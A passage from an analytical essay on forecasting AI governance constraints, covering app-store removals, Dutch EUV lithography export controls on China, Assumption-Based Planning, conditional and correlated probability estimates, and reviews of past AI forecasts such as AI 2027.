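A rule's wording seems to matter most when a store first decides whether to act. The TikTok law set a date and a ruinous fine, so Apple and Google removed the app on time despite its enormous popularity. Apple's rule on moderating content instead lets Apple decide whether a developer's fix is good enough, which gave xAI room to negotiate. But the wording can't explain why TikTok returned to the stores, since the law hadn't changed.

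An app's size is a weaker explanation. Grok and X may have been too popular to remove casually, but Talkie was removed despite having 11 million users, and small nudify apps stayed available for months until a city threatened legal action. Apple also shut 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo. Most of these closures got no news coverage, so the well-known cases are a poor guide to how Apple treats small developers.

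Politics explains more, especially the power of whoever is making the demand. Apple and Google kept Grok when three senators from the minority party asked them to remove it. The senators complained that the same companies had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. TikTok returned because the president wanted it back. Musk's standing in Washington may have protected Grok, but his lawsuit and xAI's willingness to change the app are equally good explanations, and the public record isn't enough to tell which is right.

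Senators from the same party will soon be in the majority. In November lawmakers warned Apple and other companies to crack down on nudify apps or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026). If the stores respond mainly to political power, they should act on such warnings faster in 2027, even if Apple doesn't change its rules again.

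## Lithography machines: an export control that has lasted

The Dutch government has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. By contrast, TikTok returned to Apple's and Google's app stores after 25 days, and the US government went from blocking Nvidia's H20 chip to allowing the much better H200 in eight months.

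Forecasts of China's computing power, including the Institute for Progress's low estimate of its chip output in 2026, depend heavily on this control.

### What the machines do

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, and the factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in practice.

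The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of 0.33 the limit is about 12 nanometres.

A factory without EUV can still print finer features by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, a method called multiple patterning. But each exposure takes machine time and may be slightly misaligned with the last. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips usable. Then 90% of the chips are usable with one exposure per layer, but only 67% with four.

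ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, then spent billions of euros developing the technology before customers sold chips made with it in 2019. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy EUV machines from ASML for around $250 million each. This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control the rest of the chain.

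### How the Dutch came to refuse

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. That year the United States began pressing the Dutch to stop such sales. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had first looked for a way to block the machine themselves, but that it contained too few American parts for US law to apply. They had to persuade the Dutch instead, and gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government then decided not to renew the licence.

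The Dutch later extended their controls to some DUV machines. They required licences for certain advanced immersion models from September 2023 and for two older ones, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from September 2024, according to 芯智讯's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). ASML can still sell many other DUV machines to China.

### Why a copy takes so long

EUV light is hard to produce. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of it, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections. A weak source therefore makes the machine too slow to be profitable.

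In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it said used 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source produced 15 watts. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, so with the same optics the Chinese source would print at most 6% as fast.

The mirrors are harder still, and the German company Zeiss takes months to make them. ASML also relies on thousands of other suppliers, many of which make parts to tolerances that nobody else needs. A laboratory can build one prototype with such parts salvaged from old machines, but a factory can't supply a production line that way. Chipmakers also need engineers to keep the machines calibrated, replace worn parts and update the software. ASML has trained such engineers, while a Chinese toolmaker would have to train its own on a machine that is still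 changing.

A machine that prints good patterns may still not make money. JPMorgan's analysts, writing about China's new DUV machines, say that volume production depends on yield (the share of chips that work), overlay (how precisely the layers line up), throughput, and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. All four are harder to achieve with EUV.

### What China did instead

Chinese chipmakers bought as many older machines as they could. China's share of ASML's sales was more than a third in 2024 and fell to about 16% in the first half of 2026. According to 芯智讯, China has about 343 ASML immersion machines.

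SMIC uses such machines with multiple patterning to make 7-nanometre-class chips, a name that refers to a generation of chips rather than the size of any feature. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that SMIC had packed its circuits more densely than before, but that a significant gap in energy efficiency remained.

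The Chinese state also paid for domestic machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) identifies the main producer as Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in Shanghai in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). If Aishengna meets both targets, its 25 machines will equal about 7% of the ASML immersion machines already in China. A Reuters source expected Aishengna's machines to need more testing.

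The most ambitious project was secret until December 2025, when Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The builders included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinated the companies and research institutes involved. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but no working chips, and its main weakness was its optics.

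There was still no public sign of chips from it by the following autumn. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). Huawei's confirmation makes the project harder to dismiss as a rumour, but gives little indication of how far the work has got.

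### How much SMIC and Huawei can make

*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, running its factories at 93.7% of capacity. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. These figures cover all of SMIC's products, most of which don't need its most advanced production lines, so they don't reliably show how many AI chips China can make.

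Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's advanced production lines a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and its rival Cambricon's at 11%. If the other 13 chipmakers shared the rest equally, each would get about 3.5%. They have few alternatives, since BIS's November 2026 rule closed some of the ways for Chinese designers to use TSMC.

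Huawei nevertheless now expects to launch its Ascend 960DT processor in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*. An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei more production capacity, though a better design can get more computing out of each wafer.

### What forecasters expected

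Most forecasts about Chinese lithography have not come due.

| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) will deliver an immersion DUV machine by about the end of 2021 | Aishengna, which absorbed teams from SMEE, had started production by July 2026 |
| April 2025 | China needs "many, many years" to develop EUV (ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet) | A prototype already existed when he said this, but it has made no known chips |
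| Before December 2025 | China needs about a decade to match the West (analysts) | Not due until the mid-2030s |
| December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 (government goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) | Not due |
| October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source in three to five years (Langdao Silex) | A 15-watt prototype |
| October 2026 | No viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade (experts in South Korea) | Not due |

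The forecast for SMEE that Chinese media reported in 2020 was more than four years too early, and it concerned a machine that is much easier to build. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China announced another DUV machine a few years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

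The same delay would move the 2030 estimate to the middle of the decade. Counting ASML's own 18 years from a prototype finished in early 2025 gives 2043, which is probably too pessimistic because the Chinese engineers know that the technology works and some of them helped to build it. But a first working chip in 2030 would not mean volume production that year, so forecasters should give separate dates for the two.

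### Did the control buy time or create a rival?

ASML has argued that a blockade speeds up Chinese toolmaking. IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence* (2025) likewise calls the export restrictions a catalyst for the EUV project. The timing fits this view, since China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch refused the licence. Signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

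Restrictions also give Chinese suppliers customers who might otherwise buy foreign products. SMIC's quarterly profit nearly tripled in a year to $479 million, and the company told customers to expect higher prices. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) describes a scenario in which Chinese companies ship about 9 million AI processors a year by 2030, though he accepts that manufacturing limits could prevent this. Observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

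Three people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project or of Huawei, however, told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They had no obvious reason to overstate the success of US policy. SMIC could have received its EUV machine in 2019, the year the first commercial EUV chips appeared. If the Shenzhen prototype makes chips in 2030, the refusal will have delayed China by about 11 years.

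China set up a national fund to build its own chip industry in 2014, before these controls, so they can't be the only reason for its spending. Chinese toolmakers have also advanced faster in etching and deposition, the steps that remove material from a wafer and add it, than in lithography, where foreign controls are tightest. Technical difficulty seems to have affected their progress more than the extra motivation the controls created.

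The export control probably both delayed Chinese chip production and sped up the development of China's domestic industry, but the delay is much better documented. Forecasts of Chinese chip output for 2027 should therefore give most weight to the delay, though by the mid-2030s the growth of the domestic industry could matter more.

### Why it lasted longer than the chip controls

In the three-number model, C is the cost of a bypass. It was low for the chip controls because companies could redesign chips or rent them abroad. Copying an EUV machine costs billions and takes a decade or more, and the delay reduces what the bypass is worth. Suppose escaping the constraint is worth 10 today and loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay. After 11 years it is worth about 3, so a bypass that costs 4 is no longer worthwhile. The Chinese government is paying for a bypass anyway because it wants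 independence from foreign suppliers as well as the chips.

L, the holder's loss from a waiver, is also high. By granting one, the Dutch would anger the United States, their main military ally and the home of the ASML subsidiary that makes its EUV light sources. A mistaken sale would also be hard to reverse. An H200 is outdated within a few years, but a chipmaker can use a lithography machine for decades, and Chinese engineers could take it apart to improve their own machines. The Dutch give up relatively little by refusing, since ASML has EUV customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

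Trump could approve H200 sales to China on his own, but he can't license the export of a Dutch lithography machine. China would need the Dutch government's consent and, in practice, Washington's as well. Nikon also makes older immersion machines, so a Dutch refusal to export those is of limited use unless Japan refuses too. Japan introduced its own controls in 2023, but the arrangement depends on both governments continuing to refuse exports.

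### Servicing and older machines

The EUV control does not affect the hundreds of DUV machines already in China, which SMIC needs for its most advanced chips. These machines require regular servicing. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and the servicing of those already there, including remote software updates and calibration. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their controls before the United States acted alone.

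Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Earlier versions had banned ASML from servicing restricted machines, but by then negotiators had softened the bill to require American permission instead.

Bank of America estimated that a full ban on sales and servicing would cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue, according to 芯智讯, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Fouquet argues that a ban would also backfire, because other technicians could take over the machines and the West would permanently lose its influence over them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Aishengna's production makes the argument more plausible, because its machines would give Chinese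 chipmakers an alternative if ASML's engineers left.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions in the US bill went "far, far too far" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The Dutch have also complained that the United States restricts its allies' exports while allowing powerful AI chips to go to China.

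Sjoerdsma has not threatened to license EUV sales, and doing so would be a drastic response to a dispute about older machines. The dispute is more likely to damage cooperation on DUV, where China has other possible suppliers. The softened bill would also make servicing depend on a series of American licensing decisions, which a president could trade away, as Trump did with the H200.

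## Forecasting when the constraints can change

The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines has lasted since 2019, but the American block on the H20, imposed in April 2025, was over by August. It is hard to know in advance whether a constraint will last, but a forecaster can estimate the chance that it will, as in the TikTok example, and work out what would follow if it didn't.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

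RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating current trends to a single most likely future, which made little sense once the Soviet empire had collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan.

They call an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the same method, uses the term "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would break it. Once planners have found the assumptions that are both, they define three things for each:

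- Signposts are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
- Shaping actions try to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
- Hedging actions prepare the organisation for its failure.

Suppose that in 2024 a government office planned to monitor OpenAI's training runs through Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider. The plan would have failed if OpenAI had started training elsewhere, which was plausible because its demand for computing power was growing. The change from exclusivity to a right of first refusal for Microsoft in January 2025 would have been a good signpost. As a shaping action, the office could have asked both companies for notice before they changed their contract. As a hedge, it could have drafted reporting agreements with Amazon and Google.

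Dewar and colleagues admit that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Their test was whether planners found the method useful, and the Army's planners did.

In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* did something similar for US AI policy. It listed five assumptions behind the policy, the forces that supported or threatened each one, and developments to watch. One assumption was that export controls would throttle China's chip production. Rhodium Group doubted this would hold as long as the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines already in China, a gap that the MATCH Act targeted a year later. It also expected Washington to restrict weaker chips such as the H20. That forecast was correct, but the restriction did not last.

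### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why patterns estimated under one policy can fail under another. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by tolerating more inflation. Lucas argued that such patterns depend on what people expect. If a government keeps inflation high, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and high inflation no longer comes with low unemployment.

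The Lucas critique applies to chip controls too. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of computing power a year, 80 of them in chips above a proposed performance limit. A forecaster who extrapolates from those purchases would expect a ban to cut the supply to 20. But the ban gives designers a reason to make a chip just below the limit. If the new chip replaces three-quarters of the lost computing power, supply falls only to 80. Nvidia responded to chip controls in this way with the H800 and H20.

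One way to deal with this is to make a separate, conditional forecast for each policy, allowing for how companies would respond, and then weight each one by the chance of that policy:

P(outcome) = the sum, over all policies, of P(policy) × P(outcome given that policy)

The Institute for Progress did part of this when it estimated the American lead under several export policies without predicting which one the US government would choose.

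Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast doesn't establish cause. If forecasters expect a worse economy should the Democrats win an election, the reason may be that an economy already in trouble would help the Democrats win. Similarly, Washington might approve sales of better chips to China only once Huawei could make similar ones. China would then have more computing power in the futures where Washington approved sales, but part of the increase would come from Huawei.

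Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding Huawei's output and other background facts to the conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast, but Alexander thinks AI forecasters could handle them with little extra effort. Specialised AI systems already match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and the experts he consulted thought AI systems still trailed the best humans on these. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on a computer strategy game because it can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing, which nobody can do with an export decision.

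### Three constraints over two years

As an invented example, suppose a forecast needs three constraints to last two years, and each has an 85% chance of surviving any given year. One constraint lasts both years with probability 0.85², about 72%. If the three are independent, they all last with probability 0.85⁶, about 38%, so at least one will probably fail even though each is likely to last.

Constraints often share causes of failure. A trade deal between Washington and Beijing could end a chip restriction, a rental rule and an import limit on the same day. Suppose such an event has a 10% chance each year. If each constraint's overall chance of surviving the year is still 85%, its chance of surviving all other causes of failure is 0.85 / 0.9, or about 94.4%. All three then survive one year with probability 0.9 × 0.944³, about 76%, and two years with probability 57%.

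| Causes of failure | All three last two years | All three end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | 2% |
| Partly shared (a 10% annual chance of an event that ends all three) | 57% | 19% |
| Entirely shared | 72% | 28% |

When the constraints share a cause of failure, they are more likely to fail together, and it is also more likely that none of them fails. A forecast that needs all three to hold is therefore more likely to be right, but one that needs only one to hold is less likely to be right, because the chance of losing all three rises from 2% to 19%.

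The failure of one control may also make another less likely to fail. For example, a Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them. In the extreme case, where no two of the three ever fail in the same two years, the chance that all three last drops to 17%.

A constraint's 85% chance of surviving each year shouldn't stay fixed either. In the three-number model, pressure on a constraint rises with G, the bound party's gain from escaping it, unless the costs of a waiver and a bypass rise as well. An extra data centre or a shipment of better chips is worth more as AI becomes more valuable. If the chance of survival falls from 85% in the first year to 70% in the second, the probability that three independent constraints all last both years is 21%.

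On the other hand, a constraint that has survived is more likely to be sturdy. Suppose half of all constraints are sturdy, with a 95% chance of surviving each year, and half are fragile, with a 75% chance. After a year, sturdy constraints make up a larger share of the survivors, but the average chance of surviving the next year rises only from 85% to 86%. In this example, a growing incentive to escape the constraints easily outweighs that increase.

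A lapsed constraint may also return, as several American licence requirements did in November 2026. If a constraint has a 15% chance of lapsing each year, and a lapsed one has a 30% chance of returning in the following year, the chance that it is in force at the end of the second year is 0.85² + 0.15 × 0.30, about 77%. For three independent constraints, allowing for returns raises the chance that all three are in force from 38% to 45%. These higher figures suit forecasts of whether a rule will apply on a certain date. They would mislead someone forecasting how many chips China will own, because chips that arrive during a lapse stay there.

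### Making a vague claim testable

The forecast "Export controls will limit China's compute" is almost impossible to score, because it would be true even if controls cut China's computing power by only 1%. A better forecast is that Chinese companies will have less than 15% of the world's AI computing power on 31 December 2027, counting smuggled and rented chips. Counted that way, their share was about 13 or 14% at the end of 2025. The next step is to list the constraints the forecast depends on.

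| Element | In this forecast |
|---|---|
| Holder | BIS, acting on the president's instructions, refuses licences for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more and can refuse them for large rentals to Chinese firms. Beijing separately limits imports. |
| Price of a waiver | Washington took 25% of revenue for the H200. A better chip would probably cost more, perhaps including a concession in trade talks. |
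| Bypass | Chinese firms could smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries, especially in countries that the November 2026 rule does not name. |
| Delay | BIS issued the H200 rule five weeks after Trump's announcement, but Beijing took about seven months to tell companies what they could buy. |
| Signpost | BIS raises the performance limit or suspends the rental rule. |

The forecaster can now give a probability for each policy. These are again invented.

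| Policy through 2027 | Chance of this policy | Chance that China's share stays below 15% |
|---|---|---|
| BIS keeps the chip limit and enforces the rental rule | 50% | 90% |
| BIS keeps the chip limit, but the rental rule lapses or goes unenforced | 30% | 75% |
| BIS licenses chips above the limit | 20% | 40% |

The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 76%. A forecaster who assumed that current policy would continue would have given 90%. The last figure in the table isn't lower partly because chips that BIS approves in the summer of 2027 might not be running in China by December.

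Dewar and colleagues write that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. A change in BIS's published limit meets that standard. Chinese announcements of progress in lithography may not, if they are partly meant to influence Washington, as Ahn Jin-ho suspects. It also helps to decide in advance how much a signpost would change the forecast. For example, if forecasters responded to news that BIS was preparing to raise the limit by moving 20 percentage points of probability from the first policy to the third, the overall probability would fall to about 66%.

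### How well forecasters have done

The best evidence about people who forecast AI is about technical progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

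Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Misjudging AI capabilities can also lead forecasters to misjudge constraints. Someone who underestimates how valuable AI will become will also underestimate how much companies would give up to escape a constraint, and so will expect the constraint to last longer than it does.

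Reviews of *AI 2027* give a less consistent picture of political forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by *AI 2027* co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. But seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power.

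In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that this group of forecasters has predicted technology much better than politics. In 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. *AI 2027* seems to Nardo to treat the political response to AI as external to its model.

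*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent record of 53 of the scenario's predictions, found the opposite pattern in spring 2026. Predictions about safety, security and governance were tending to come true early, while most of those about capabilities were running late. However, its most prominent example of an early result is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finding thousands of unknown software flaws about a year ahead of the scenario. Finding those flaws is at least as much a capability as a risk, so the pattern is weak evidence that the scenario's predictions about governments are reliable.

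Grading political predictions also takes more judgment. *AI 2027* describes "AI safety sympathizers" being sidelined or fired from the leading AI company in 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* compares this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge then blocked the designation. A generous grader could count this as an early success, but the scenario was about individuals rather than a company, and it didn't predict the court's decision. FutureSearch, which had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, also noted how little had been seen of China, which plays a major part in the scenario.

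Prediction markets provide far more data. *The knowability of the future* covers about one million contracts and finds their prices well calibrated overall, so events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), which studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that prices in political markets were too close to 50%.

To correct a price, Le converts it to log-odds and multiplies by a slope, which is 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they close. For a price of 70%, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 83%. This calculation leaves out a second correction for any general bias towards "yes" or "no". Applying the same slope to an export licence would be risky, because the political category combines government policy with elections.

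There is little data on forecasting accuracy that separates AI policy from AI capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 11 questions about benchmarks, OpenAI's risk categories, revenue and public concern about AI. None of them was about a law or a licence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions, but the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

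The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes AI policy. With 26 days left, its forecasters gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026. A question that easy is a poor test of forecasting skill. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* argues that people worried about AI should explicitly forecast near-term policy, partly to correct their own political strategy.

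A forecaster would need about 50 independent cases to tell with reasonable confidence whether constraints given an 85% chance of surviving do survive 85% of the time rather than 75%. No public record of AI governance forecasts seems to come close to that size.

### Is the extra work worthwhile?

Modelling every constraint would make a forecast unusable. A forecaster can leave out any constraint whose failure wouldn't change the conclusion, even if it is likely to fail. For example, the limit on H200 sales was vulnerable, but *AI 2027*'s estimate of China's share of computing power hardly depended on it.

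A forecast often depends far more on one or two numbers than on the rest. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* cites a review of an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed training methods would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, and that error skewed the whole estimate.

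Invented probabilities can give false precision. Nobody knows that a constraint has an 85% chance of surviving a year. If the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, the chance that three independent constraints all last two years is between 18% and 74%, so quoting only the 38% implied by the 85% figure would be misleading. But a forecaster who leaves out the possibility that constraints will change is in effect giving them a 100% chance of lasting, which is also an invented number and usually a worse one. Where even a range would be guesswork, forecasters can still use Assumption-Based Planning, because it requires only a judgment that failure is plausible.

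Predicting that a rule will fail may also help it fail. Companies that expect a rule to disappear may put off complying with it, and an official who expects companies to get around a rule may sell a waiver while it still has value. Microsoft may have reasoned this way about its exclusive rights over OpenAI. But predicting failure can also lead people to strengthen a rule. Members of Congress who expected Chinese firms to keep renting American chips abroad wrote a bill to stop them.

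If forecasters could measure how publishing a forecast changes the outcome, they could allow for it. Suppose the chance that a rule lapses is 30% plus a fifth of the probability they publish. They should then publish 37.5%, the only figure that remains correct once people have read it. In practice, nobody knows the size of the effect, or even its direction. This uncertainty is a reason to publish the conditions that would save the rule along with the probability that it lapses, but it doesn't justify publishing a number the forecaster doesn't believe.

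For a short forecast, treating constraints as fixed can be a useful simplification. Three independent constraints that each have an 85% chance of lasting a year have a 96% chance of all lasting the next month, so modelling them would rarely be worthwhile. Dewar and colleagues also consider it reasonable to plan for a single future when the world is stable. The exception is a short period that contains a scheduled decision. A one-month forecast about TikTok made on 1 January 2025 would have had to cover the Supreme Court's ruling, the start of the ban and Trump's order not to enforce it, which all happened within four days.
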